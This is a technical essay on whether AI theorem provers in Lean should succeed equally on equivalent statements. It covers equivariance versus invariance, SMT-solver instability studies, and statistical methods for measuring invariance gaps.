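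The prover must also divide its budget among states. *BFS-Prover* (2025) ranks each state by the sum of the log-probabilities of the tactics that led to it, divided by a power of the number of steps. Suppose the opening t has probability 0.1. In a search that begins at T, the state L(T′) enters the queue with a score of log 0.1, behind every state with a higher score, whereas in a search that begins at T′, the prover explores it immediately. The disadvantage persists in the search from T, because the low probability of t still counts in the score of every later state on that path.

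Other searches divide the budget differently. *HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a best-first search that visits each state only once and takes a fixed number of samples, so it never retries a state where those samples gave poor tactics. It also describes a tree search that can return to a state, but the number of samples each state gets depends on an importance score that changes during the search. The number T′ gets then depends on what else the search has found on the way from T.

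### Equivariance does not give invariance

Suppose a prover is equivariant, and t is an arrow from T to T′. One way to prove T is to open with t and continue with any proof of T′. By equivariance, the prover does this with probability P(attempt begins with t | T) × s(T′). It may also find proofs that open differently, so

s(T) ≥ P(attempt begins with t | T) · s(T′).

Any improvement on T′ therefore raises the minimum success probability on T. But if the prover rarely starts with t, this minimum is low, and equivalent statements can have very different success rates.

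The previous section's theorems about n + 1 and 1 + n show how this can happen. Both have the hypothesis h : m = n + 1. One has the goal n + 1 = m and the other has the goal 1 + n = m. The tactic `rw [Nat.add_comm]` swaps the two numbers in the sum, so it turns either goal into the other, and the statements are equivalent. Now imagine a next-tactic prover without a search that chooses its tactics as follows:

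| Goal | `exact h.symm` | `rw [Nat.add_comm]` | Other tactics, all failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| n + 1 = m | 76% (proves it) | 20% | 4% |
| 1 + n = m | 70% (fails) | 25% | 5% |

Let x be the success probability on n + 1 = m and y the success probability on 1 + n = m. The prover can prove the first goal directly or swap the numbers and continue from the other goal, so x = 0.76 + 0.20y. It can prove 1 + n = m only by swapping first, so y = 0.25x. The solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2.

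This prover is fully equivariant because it uses only the current state, yet its success rates on two equivalent statements differ by 60 percentage points. The inequality is exact in one direction (0.2 = 0.25 × 0.8) but gives only a weak bound in the other (0.8 ≥ 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04). The gap would close if the prover always began 1 + n = m by swapping 1 and n.

Olejniczak and colleagues introduce success invariance as a less restrictive condition than equivariance. It is less detailed, but equivariance doesn't imply it, as this example shows, and it doesn't imply equivariance either. A whole-proof prover might prove each statement half the time by writing `omega`, but write nonsense whenever it starts a proof of 1 + n = m with the swap. Its success rates would be equal, but its continuations after the swap would not match its attempts at n + 1 = m.

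### What happens if every tactic is allowed

Including more tactics in R makes more pairs of statements equivalent, so invariance becomes a stronger requirement. Olejniczak and colleagues arrange the possible categories in a hierarchy. The lowest categories allow only a restricted set of tactics. The next level is the category of all Lean tactic sequences, and the top level is an abstract category with an arrow for every logically valid way of reducing one statement to another. Invariance at any level implies invariance at the levels below. They regard invariance at the top level as ideal for a prover but unreachable.

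The implications are correct, but at the top two levels any two theorems are equivalent, just as they are under provable equivalence. The cause is a standard tactic, `suffices`. According to the Lean Language Reference, `suffices h : t' from e` replaces the goal t with t′, provided that e proves t in a context where h : t′ is available. The proof e is free to ignore h. This makes it possible to turn an easy theorem into an unrelated one:

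```lean
theorem easy (x : ℕ) (h : x > 1) : x > 0 := by
  revert x     -- goal: ∀ x : ℕ, x > 1 → x > 0
  suffices aux : ∀ n : ℕ, 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20 from
    fun x h => by omega
  intro n      -- goal: 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20
```

`revert` moves the variable and its hypothesis into the goal. `suffices` then puts the divisibility claim in place of this goal, and `omega` proves the old goal without using the new one. After `intro n`, the state is exactly the initial state of `opened`, so there is an arrow from `easy` to `opened`. The return arrow has the same form:

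```lean
theorem opened (n : ℕ) : 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20 := by
  revert n     -- goal: ∀ n : ℕ, 12 ∣ 4^(n + 1) + 20
  suffices aux : ∀ x : ℕ, x > 1 → x > 0 from known
  intro x h    -- h : x > 1, goal: x > 0
```

Here `known` stands for any proof of the divisibility theorem. The same three steps connect any two provable statements, in both directions. This holds even if nobody has found the proofs, because the definition only requires that the arrows exist. The top category contains all these arrows, so it has the same problem. Even the step from x > 1 to x > 0 has a return arrow whenever both versions of the statement are theorems.

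Invariance with respect to all tactics would therefore require a prover to have the same success probability on every theorem. In practice, that probability would have to be 0, even on 2 + 2 = 4, because some theorems have no proof short enough for the prover to write and for Lean to check in the time allowed. For example, some theorem statements are themselves too long for Lean to process in time.

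Olejniczak and colleagues describe the variants in miniF2F-rw as equivalent with respect to all Lean tactics, but this is true of any two provable problems. They also correctly describe the variation they observe as a lower bound on how far a prover departs from the ideal, but any prover that can prove easy theorems and not hard ones is already very far from it. Their experiments are informative because the variants are close rewordings of the originals, which the general definition doesn't require.

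Restricting R to reversible rewriting with library lemmas is much better, but a smaller version of the problem can return. Lean has a standard equation that rewrites a = a as `True`. If the permitted rewrites include this equation, every theorem they can reduce to the form a = a is equivalent to `True`, and so to every other such theorem. The formula for the sum of the numbers below n would be one of these theorems if the permitted rewrites also included the library lemma that states it.

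Limiting the number of rewrites doesn't solve this. If the limit is two and A and C are four rewrites apart, they don't directly count as equivalent. But some statement B is two rewrites from each, so s(A) = s(B) and s(B) = s(C), which together imply s(A) = s(C). Anyone who claims that a prover is success-invariant therefore has to specify which rewrites are permitted.

### Accuracy, pass@k and identical proofs

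A prover that always fails is perfectly invariant, because its success probability is 0 on every statement. A prover that succeeds 90% of the time on one wording and 70% on another is not invariant, but it is more useful on both wordings than a prover that succeeds 50% of the time on each.

Equal pass@k scores don't establish invariance either. For a single statement, pass@k increases with s(T), so exactly equal values would imply equal success probabilities. But success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 give pass@32 values that differ by less than one part in a billion, far too little for an experiment to detect. Benchmark averages can hide gaps even with a single attempt. Suppose a prover has success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two seeds, and 0.1 and 0.9 on their respective variants. The seeds and variants have the same average pass@k for every k, although the success probability on each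 variant differs from that on its seed by 80 percentage points.

An invariant prover can give different proofs of equivalent statements. It might prove n + 1 = m with `h.symm` and 1 + n = m with `omega`, and it would still satisfy the definition as long as its total probability of success is the same for both. Requiring identical proofs would make little sense in Lean, where a script that proves one wording can fail on another. The Lean Language Reference also notes that there is no technical reason to prefer one proof term of a proposition over another.

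## Should a prover succeed equally on equivalent statements?

Olejniczak and colleagues motivate success invariance by pointing out that anyone with a proof of one statement can turn it into a proof of an equivalent one. If a prover could always make this transfer, getting better at one theorem would make it better at every equivalent version. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Equivalent statements have the same mathematical content.
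2. Short, routine steps turn a proof of one into a proof of the other.
3. A competent prover finds those steps at little cost.
4. Therefore, its success probability should be nearly the same on both.

The inequality from the previous section makes the word "nearly" precise. If a prover converts T into T′ with probability c and then does as well as it would have on T′, then s(T) ≥ c · s(T′). If c is 0.95 and the prover succeeds on T′ 80% of the time, it must succeed on T at least 76% of the time. For any value of s(T′), s(T) can be lower by at most 1 − c, which here is 5 percentage points.

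The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but none of them is true of all equivalent statements.

### Same content, different hints

Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so the claim about content only makes sense for a narrower kind of equivalence. The claim is hard to deny for close rewordings, but even then one wording can include information that helps with the proof. For example, the miniF2F problem about x² + 4x + 4 < 20 has a variant with (x + 2)² < 20, and a prover that receives the variant doesn't have to factor the expression.

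Older, hand-built provers also benefit from hints of this sort. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaboration to determine which algebraic laws imply which others, advises users of the provers Vampire and Prover9 that adding formulas that already follow from the premises can make the search much faster. The extra formulas don't change the content of the problem, but the prover no longer has to derive them.

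However, a hint can only save a prover the work of finding it. Factoring x² + 4x + 4 is one short step, so this hint justifies only a small difference in success. In general, the reasonable difference depends on how long the conversion is and how hard it is to find.

### Tactics that depend on the form of an expression

Lean's automatic tactics can succeed on one wording and fail on another. Here is an example with `omega`:

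```lean
example (x y : ℕ) (h : x * y = 5) : x * y + 1 = 6 := by omega
example (x y : ℕ) (h : x * y = 5) : y * x + 1 = 6 := by omega  -- error
```

`omega` handles only linear arithmetic, so it treats the product of two variables as a single unknown. In the second theorem, it treats x · y and y · x as unrelated unknowns. Adding `rw [Nat.mul_comm y x]` before `omega` solves the problem.

The tactic `simp` simplifies expressions by using equations from left to right, which makes it sensitive to the direction of a hypothesis:

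```lean
(f : ℕ → ℕ) (a : ℕ) (h : ∀ x, f (f x) = x) : f (f (f (f a))) = a
(f : ℕ → ℕ) (a : ℕ) (h : ∀ x, x = f (f x)) : f (f (f (f a))) = a
```

For the first theorem, `simp [h]` removes two copies of f at a time until the goal is a = a. For the second, the same command would add copies of f, possibly forever. Adding an arrow fixes this, because `simp [← h]` uses the hypothesis backwards.

`nlinarith`, a tactic for inequalities, gives a more interesting case:

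```lean
(a b : ℝ) : 0 ≤ (a - b)^2
(a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a^2 + b^2
```

These are the same inequality, since (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b². `nlinarith` looks for squares in the problem, adds the fact that each is at least 0, multiplies pairs of known inequalities, and searches for a combination of the results that proves the goal. The first statement contains the square it needs, but the second contains only a² and b², so the user has to supply the missing square by writing `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`.

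All three repairs are short, which is a good reply to the objection that proofs of equivalent statements can differ greatly in length. If k steps convert T into T′, the shortest proof of T is at most k steps longer than that of T′. The lengths can therefore differ greatly only if the conversion in one direction is long.

Some conversions are long, and others are short only because the library contains the right lemma. For example, Mathlib's formula for the sum of the numbers below n makes that problem trivial, but without it the conversion would have to contain the whole proof by induction. The second premise is therefore true only of pairs whose conversion is short in the library being used.

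But a short conversion can still be hard to find. For example, the hint `sq_nonneg (a - b)` is only a few characters long, but it contains the whole idea of the proof.

### Finding the conversion

Suppose a prover has 20 plausible tactics to choose from at every step. There are then 20 candidate proofs with one step, 400 with two and 8,000 with three. A conversion that adds one step to the proof therefore multiplies the number of candidates by 20. A good prover will not try them all, but it still has to pick out the right one.

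The prover also receives only one of the two statements, while researchers who test invariance have both, along with the conversion between them. A prover working on T has no indication that an easier T′ exists, or what it looks like.

No algorithm can decide whether any two statements are provably equivalent. If one could, we could apply it to any statement T and the trivial statement `True` to learn whether T has a proof. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this even for first-order logic, which is much simpler than Lean's. This limit matters less for a test of invariance, because the test can be limited to pairs with a known short conversion. A search through all tactic sequences up to a fixed length will eventually find that conversion, so the main difficulty is the size of the search.

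Even trivial changes can be hard to undo perfectly. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for SMT solvers, which determine whether a list of formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can all be true together. The goal was to rewrite each input into a normal form, so that all equivalent versions would reach the solver as the same text. Flipped inequalities are easy to handle, because one can replace every a < b with b > a. Reordering combined with renaming is much harder. Sorting the formulas alphabetically requires fixed names, and numbering the symbols as they appear requires a fixed order, but here both can change. The paper shows that computing a perfect normal form is as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels, for which no polynomial-time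 algorithm was known at the time.

This worst case hardly matters for theorem provers. An SMT input can contain hundreds of formulas, but a competition problem in Lean usually has only a few hypotheses, and three hypotheses have only six possible orders. Amrollahi and colleagues' approximate method, which sorts the formulas by shape, renames the symbols and sorts again, reduced the variation in solving times with little overhead.

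Renaming symbols alone need not lower a prover's success rate. In *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning*, Olšák, Kaliszyk and Urban designed a neural network that reads formulas as a graph in which the symbols have no names, so its output doesn't depend on what the symbols are called. It doesn't depend on the order of the formulas either. The design loses slightly too much information, because it encodes f(s, t, s) and f(t, s, t) identically even though they are different expressions. Olšák and colleagues accept this because such cases are rare.

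A change of representation is harder to deal with. Most people can multiply 73 by 27 on paper, but few could multiply LXXIII by XXVII without first converting to Arabic numerals. The conversion is easy for anyone who knows both systems, but someone who had only ever used Roman numerals would have to invent place value first.

### People and puzzles with the same structure

The psychologists John Hayes and Herbert Simon tested how people cope with such changes in experiments published in 1977. Their puzzles involve three monsters holding globes of different sizes. In the "move" version the monsters pass globes to one another, and in the "change" version they shrink and expand the globes.

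Both versions are equivalent to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves three disks among three pegs, one disk at a time, under rules about which disk may go where. In the move version, the globes correspond to the disks and the monsters to the pegs. In the change version, the monsters correspond to the disks and the three possible globe sizes to the pegs. All three puzzles have the same 27 positions and the same legal moves between them, so a solution of one translates directly into a solution of the others.

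People took about twice as long to solve the change version as the move version. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tested a wider range of disguises and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the ordinary puzzle with disks and pegs. Later work suggests that much of the difference comes from working memory. Some sets of rules are harder to keep in mind, and a puzzle becomes easier when its objects prevent illegal moves. The differences were much smaller when people solved the puzzles on a computer instead of thinking aloud with pencil and paper.

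The translation from monsters to disks takes only a few sentences to explain, and anyone who made it would have a much easier puzzle to solve. The participants had no reason to look for it. So a competent reasoner doesn't always find a short conversion with little effort.

These results don't justify every failure of invariance, though. The puzzles differed in what the objects were and what the solver did with them, and nobody would expect a puzzle to take 16 times as long just because the monsters had different names. The results are also solving times rather than success rates, although the two are related because a strict time limit would turn many of the slow solutions into failures.

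### Conventional solvers are sensitive too

Conventional solvers work by explicit logical rules rather than learning from text as language models do, but they are also sensitive to wording, even to changes as small as the order of the formulas.

Competition organisers take it for granted that a prover should succeed equally on equivalent statements. According to *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024), the organisers of CASC, a competition for automatic theorem provers, shuffle the problems so that "no system receives an advantage or disadvantage due to the specific presentation". Shuffling makes the competition fairer but doesn't make any prover invariant. Vampire's developers prepared for the shuffling by running their search strategies on shuffled problems, several times if necessary, and giving fractional credit to a strategy that solved a problem in only some of its runs.

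The effect on Vampire is substantial. In one experiment, a randomised version of the prover ran at least ten times on each first-order problem in TPTP, a standard library, with a limit of about 15 seconds per run. It solved 8,720 problems every time and another 965 only some of the time, so about a tenth of the problems it could solve depended on luck. The randomised version also shuffled some of the prover's internal choices, so the order of the input explains only part of this. Switching off AVATAR, a component that splits problems into cases, reduced the number of luck-dependent problems to 448 but made the prover weaker. Without AVATAR, Vampire never solved 661 problems that it had always solved before, and always solved only 135 that it had never solved before.

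The best-known measurements for SMT solvers come from *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023). Programmers use these solvers to verify software: a verification tool translates the claim that a piece of code is correct into a query, and the solver tries to prove it. *Mariposa* took 17,043 queries from six verification projects and shuffled their formulas, renamed their symbols, or changed the solver's random seed. It tested each query with 60 versions of each kind of change and a limit of 60 seconds. A query counted as stable if the solver proved at least 95% of the versions, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between, with statistical tests to allow for chance.

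Zhou and colleagues also make a careful version of the argument for invariance. They write that it seems reasonable to expect similar performance because their changes preserve a query's meaning and syntactic structure. This claim is much narrower than one about all equivalent statements, and it avoids most of the objections above.

The solver Z3 mostly met this expectation. In its newest version at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable, and the rate in the worst project was 5.0%. Zhou and colleagues plot the share of unstable queries against time limits of up to 150 seconds for two of the projects. In both, the share stayed about the same as the limit increased, after some early fluctuation.

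Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found a wider range. They ran Z3 and another solver, cvc5, on about 60,000 shuffled queries, and between 0% and 29% were unstable, depending on the solver and the type of query. The 29% is for Z3 on hard queries from model checking, a method that searches a program's possible states for errors. This high rate is not surprising, because Evans and colleagues chose these queries after at least one of the two solvers had run out of time on them. But even on queries that the solvers always finished, solving times varied more, relative to their average, when the average was longer. If AI provers behave similarly, we should expect the largest gaps on problems near the limit of what a prover can do.

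### Is the sensitivity avoidable?

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that SMT problems are NP-hard or worse. Solvers rely on rules of thumb to avoid an exponentially long search, and a small change in the input can make the search proceed very differently. On this view, solvers can't handle hard problems without some sensitivity to such changes.

In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues argued that most of the instability users encounter has more ordinary causes. They examined 11 unstable queries and traced six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings and three to wrong expectations about how Z3 works. All 11 had a fix. They didn't choose the queries systematically, and some came from bug reports, so we can't infer that the same is true of most unstable queries.

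One of their examples is small enough to follow by hand. The input consists of two formulas:

- A(0) or B(0) is true.
- For every x, A(x) and B(x) are both false.

With x = 0, the second formula contradicts the first. But Z3 doesn't try every x, and in this example it tries 0 only if the truth of A(0) matters to the case it is working on. If Z3 starts by making A(0) true, it tries 0 and finds the contradiction. If it starts by making B(0) true, the first formula is already satisfied and A(0) no longer matters, so Z3 never tries 0, and it returns "unknown". When Cebeci and colleagues made Z3 choose its cases uniformly at random, it found the contradiction half the time.

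In another of the 11 queries, Z3 sorted alternatives in an order that depended on the names of the symbols, and its settings made it try the leftmost alternative first. Renaming a function could therefore change the order of the whole search, even though the name has nothing to do with the difficulty of the problem.

A year later, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, removed a more general cause. Z3 limits how many times it may apply general formulas in a chain, since such chains can go on forever. The old method of counting depended on the order in which the solver explored its cases, so the same step could be within the limit in one run and beyond it in another. Cebeci and colleagues replaced it with a count designed not to depend on the order. They then ran Z3 on 55 queries from a benchmark of unstable ones, with 100 versions of each:

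| | Old count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with both "proved" and "unknown" results | 27 | 4 |
| Runs that ended in "unknown" | 489 | 29 |
| Runs that ran out of time | 1,813 | 1,779 |

The first kind of instability almost disappeared, with no loss of speed. The number of timeouts hardly changed, so the fix did little to reduce the part of the problem caused by long searches.

Irrelevant formulas are another major cause of instability. *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, a follow-up by Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues to their 2023 study, attributed 78% of the instability in existing sets of queries to formulas that the proof doesn't need. One remedy is to remove these formulas before the search begins. *Sundance* (2026), which presents a small new SMT solver, lists others, including normal forms and tools that repair unstable queries, and concludes that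 none of them fully solves the problem.

So strong solvers can be sensitive to wording, but that doesn't mean we should accept it. Some of this sensitivity came from bugs and arbitrary choices that nobody would defend. It also bothers users. Amrollahi and colleagues report that instability ranked second among more than 100 issues raised in interviews with people who use or build on SMT solvers, and many of those users said they would welcome a more stable solver even if it were slower.

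### A norm limited by the cost of conversion

The objections leave a weaker norm standing: the gap between two equivalent statements should be no larger than the cost of converting one into the other can explain. To state it more exactly, write s(T, B) for the success probability on T when each attempt may use B tokens. Suppose that a competent prover would convert T into T′ with probability c, using k tokens. Then we should expect

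s(T, B) ≥ c · s(T′, B − k).

Having to convert the statement can lower the prover's chance of success because the prover may fail to make the conversion and because making it uses tokens that the rest of the proof may need. The second effect is usually negligible for a one-line conversion. If the line takes 30 tokens and the limit is 2,000, then 1,970 remain for the rest of the proof.

When the conversion works in both directions, the inequality applies in both directions, with a separate c and k for each. If both conversions are free, the two inequalities give s(T) = s(T′), which is success invariance.

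The weaker norm also avoids several problems with the general definition. Converting Fermat's Last Theorem into 2 + 2 = 4 would take a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so c is practically 0 and the norm requires nothing. Long chains of rewrites are no longer a problem either, because c falls with each step. If a prover makes each step with probability 0.95, then c is about 0.81 for four steps and 0.36 for twenty. The norm also makes sense for tactics that lose information. After `exfalso`, a prover can never succeed if the hypotheses are consistent, so the inequality only requires s(T) ≥ 0.

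The weak point is the value of c, which has to be estimated independently of the gap. Otherwise we could excuse any gap by calling the conversion difficult. One way to estimate it is to give the prover T′ as a known theorem and ask it to derive T, counting only proofs that use T′. This would measure how well the prover carries out the conversion when given T′, but not how often it would find T′ unprompted. To judge that, we could check whether a fixed routine, such as running `simp` or trying both sides of an equation, reaches T′ without being given it. If a simple routine can find the conversion, we should expect a competent prover to find it too.

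**When only a variable is renamed**, the conversion needs no proof steps, only a consistent change of names, so c is 1 and k is 0. The norm then allows no gap beyond sampling noise. This holds even when a name is a useful hint, such as `hprime` for the hypothesis that p is prime, because the hypothesis itself contains the same information and reading it takes very little work.

**A swapped equation.** Turning b = a into a = b takes one short step, as does swapping the two numbers in a greatest common divisor. In the earlier example with 200000 and 20!, the swap reduced DeepSeek-Prover-V2's successes from 63 to 44 out of 64. This gap satisfies the norm only if c is at most 44/63, or about 0.70. That would mean allowing a competent prover to miss a one-step swap 30% of the time, which seems far too generous. The prover can't predict which order will work better, but it could choose one at random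 in each attempt, which would give it a success rate of about 84% on both statements.

The two statements about 20 + 4 · 4ⁿ are further apart, since converting between them takes about four routine steps. With c = 0.95 for each step, the success rate on the harder wording should be at least 0.81 × 0.97, or about 79%. The prover succeeded 20% of the time. Even if it completed each step only 80% of the time, the norm would require about 40%.

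**A change of representation.** Here the direction matters. Anyone can multiply out (a − b)², so a prover should do at least about as well on 0 ≤ (a − b)² as on 2ab ≤ a² + b². It may do worse on 2ab ≤ a² + b², where it has to find the square, but the gap should be small because the inequality is so well known. With more variables, writing an expression as a sum of squares can be the whole problem, and then even a very large gap is acceptable. Similarly, the people who struggled with the monsters and their globes would have had to invent the disks and pegs themselves, so their slow solutions don't violate the norm.

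## How to measure an invariance gap

To decide whether the work of converting one statement into the other can explain the whole gap, we first need to measure the gap. Researchers estimate success probabilities from counts of successes, and two statements with the same probability will often have different counts by chance. The invariance gap is the difference that remains after allowing for this noise.

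The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the permitted rewrites.
2. Build the variants and check that they are equivalent to the seed.
3. Make n attempts at each version, with the same settings.
4. Estimate the success probability of each version as successes divided by n.
5. Separate real variation from chance.

### Building the variants and choosing the settings

Researchers should choose the rewrites before they look at any results. Otherwise they could keep rewording a problem until the prover failed, and the gap would partly reflect how long they had searched. To estimate the average gap, they should also choose the rewrites at random from those permitted, because searching for the worst wording would measure the worst case instead.

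Each variant needs an equivalence certificate. A person should also check the variant, because a certificate can't show whether the rewording reveals the answer. Olejniczak and colleagues removed variants in which some of the algebra was already done, as well as needlessly odd ones, such as those with 0! in place of 1.

Checking that variants are equivalent can introduce bias. When simple tactics failed on part of a certificate, Olejniczak and colleagues used DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was also one of the provers under test. Variants whose certificates this model couldn't complete were therefore more likely to be excluded, which may have made its measured gap smaller. People repaired some of the failed certificates by hand, so the effect may be slight.

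Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour. At temperature zero, a prover writes practically the same proof every time, so its estimated success rate on each wording is either 0 or 1. Two wordings with success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 at the original temperature could come out as 1 and 0, which would turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

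### Five measures

Suppose a prover has a success probability of 0.9 on a seed and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on its three variants. Four common measures give very different impressions of this prover:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seed minus average variant | 0.9 − 0.6 | 30 points |
| Ratio of variant to seed pass@1 | 0.6 / 0.9 | 67% |
| Spread within the problem (best minus worst) | 0.9 − 0.3 | 60 points |
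| Success on every version, one attempt each | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 15% |

A fifth measure needs a whole benchmark. It counts the problems the prover solves only in the original version and those it solves only in the reworded version.

The success rate on the seed statement minus the average success rate on its variants shows whether the prover does better on the benchmark's own wording, for example because it saw that wording in training. The spread in success rates across all versions treats the seed like any other version, so it also picks up differences among the variants.

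The ratio, which researchers use with the Ineq-Comp benchmark, is harder to interpret. A fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 8% to 4% both give 50%. The ratio also depends on k, rising from 67% at k = 1 to 98% at k = 8 for the prover in the table.

The rate at which a prover succeeds on every version is useful to someone who needs a dependable prover, but it depends on accuracy as well as invariance. A prover with a 0.6 probability of success on each of four versions is perfectly invariant, but it succeeds on all four only 13% of the time.

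### Chance alone creates a spread

Suppose a prover makes 64 attempts at each of 12 versions of a problem, and its success probability is exactly 0.5 on all of them. The standard error of each estimate, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√(s(1 − s)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/64) ≈ 0.06.

The highest and lowest of 12 such estimates are on average about 3.3 standard errors apart, or 20 percentage points. So even this perfectly invariant prover would appear to do better on some wordings than others, with 38 or 39 successes on the best and 25 or 26 on the worst. With only 16 attempts per version, the average gap would be about 40 points.

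To find out whether the versions really differ, we can compare the variation in the counts with what chance would produce. Let cᵢ be the number of successes on version i and p the success rate over all m versions together. The chi-squared statistic is

X² = Σ (cᵢ − np)² / (np(1 − p)).

If all the success probabilities are equal, X² is about m − 1 on average. For 12 versions that is 11, and X² exceeds 19.7 only 5% of the time. Here are invented results for two provers, each with 384 successes in 768 attempts:

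| Prover | Successes out of 64 on each version | X² | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38, 36, 35, 34, 33, 32, 32, 31, 30, 29, 28, 26 | 8.3 | 0 |
| B | 50, 47, 44, 40, 36, 32, 32, 28, 24, 20, 17, 14 | 96.6 | 18 points |

Unlike prover B's results, prover A's look just like those of an invariant prover, even though its best and worst versions are 19 points apart. The last column gives the estimated standard deviation of the true success probabilities. It is calculated by subtracting the part due to chance from the variance of the 12 estimates, then taking the square root. The part due to chance is the average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1), where p̂ is the estimate for one version. For prover A, the subtraction gives a slightly negative number, which counts as zero.

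The threshold of 19.7 is approximate and becomes unreliable when successes or failures are rare. In that case, a computer can repeatedly shuffle the successes among all the attempts and count how often X² is at least as large as the observed value.

Testing each problem separately also produces false positives. With a 5% threshold, testing all 488 problems in miniF2F would flag about 24 even if the prover were invariant. One solution is to add up X² over all the problems and test the total. Another is to correct for the number of tests, which is easy with *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing AI evaluations.

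Striking examples need the same correction. On two equivalent statements about the greatest common divisor of 200000 and 20!, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 succeeded in 63 of 64 attempts on one and 44 of 64 on the other. If the two success probabilities were equal, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 4 in a million (by Fisher's exact test). Even if somebody had picked this pair as the most extreme of 5,700, chance would produce a split this uneven somewhere among them only about 2% of the time.

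A more elaborate method is to fit one statistical model to all the results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend mixed models, which separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. *New Report*, a summary of this work by NIST, the US standards institute, compares two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from one question to another. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question but varied less from one question to another. To test invariance, one could add a level to the model for the wording, between the question and the attempt.

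### Pass@k can hide a gap or magnify it

The earlier examples showed that a gap can shrink or grow with k. Both effects can be extreme. At k = 32, success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 both give over 99.9%, while 0.05 and 0.01 end up far apart:

| k | s = 0.9 | s = 0.2 | Gap | s = 0.05 | s = 0.01 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 70.0 points | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 points |
| 8 | 100.0% | 83.2% | 16.8 points | 33.7% | 7.7% | 25.9 points |
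| 32 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 80.6% | 27.5% | 53.1 points |

No single k suits both easy and hard problems. The best remedy is to publish the number of successes for every statement, so that readers can calculate pass@k for any k up to n. On hard problems, even these counts may not show which statement is easier for the prover. If it makes 64 attempts at each of two statements, with success probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01, it would be expected to prove the first about three times and the second about once, but luck could reverse the order.

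### Gaps in opposite directions cancel

The prover in the earlier example has success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on two seeds, and 0.1 and 0.9 on their variants. Its average gap is zero, although its success probability changes by 80 percentage points on each problem.

Ignoring the signs and averaging the sizes of the gaps prevents the cancellation, but it counts noise as a gap. With 64 attempts per version, an invariant prover with a success probability of 0.5 would show an average difference of about 7 points. It is better to square the differences and subtract the noise. For each problem, calculate

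(p̂₀ − p̂₁)² − p̂₀(1 − p̂₀)/(n − 1) − p̂₁(1 − p̂₁)/(n − 1),

where p̂₀ is the estimate for the seed and p̂₁ the estimate for the variant. Then average the results over the benchmark and take the square root. In the example, this would give about 80 points, apart from sampling error.

McNemar's exact test, a paired test, is appropriate for comparing the number of problems solved only in the first version with the number solved only in the second. It ignores problems that the prover solved in both versions or in neither. If neither version is easier overall, then for each remaining problem, the one solved version is equally likely to be the first or the second.

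*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university mathematics, reports such counts for 30 problems that experts reworded. One prover solved six problems only in the original version and none only in the reworded version. The probability of a split this uneven by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. Several other provers had a split of four to two, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 0.69.

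The split of six to none is the most uneven among 14 models, so its probability needs correcting for the number of models compared. Holm's method, one of the corrections in *evalci*, multiplies the smallest of 14 probabilities by 14. This gives 0.44, so the result is no longer significant. Counts this small can't establish much, since even a split of five to none has a probability of 0.06 before correction.

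The test also detects only an imbalance between the two versions. If a prover solved ten problems only in the first version and ten others only in the second, the test would show no sign of a gap, although the result changed on 20 problems. Those 20 changes don't prove a gap either, because they could be due to chance. A prover that has a success probability of 0.5 on both versions and makes one attempt at each will solve exactly one of them half the time.

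Pairing still helps when there are many attempts per version. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. Suppose success probabilities on 244 problems have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between seeds and variants is 0.9. Comparing the two averages as if they came from unrelated problems gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the gap. Pairing reduces it to 1.1 points, so a gap of 3 points would go from undetectable to fairly clear.

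Miller also calculates how much repeated attempts help. If the success probabilities of the questions are evenly spread between 0 and 1, making four attempts per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Measuring gaps between paired versions takes more attempts. With the same even spread, and true gaps that have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 33 attempts per version are needed to reduce the noise in a measured gap to the size of the real variation among the gaps.

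### Variants of one seed are not independent

A benchmark with 244 seeds and 12 variants of each has almost 3,000 variants, but the results on them aren't independent, because a prover that can't do the mathematics in a problem will probably fail on all 12 of its variants.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school-level word problems made from templates. A small language model answered samples of 100 questions. The standard deviation of its average score across samples was 2.7 points when each question came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each sample contained ten variants of each of ten templates.

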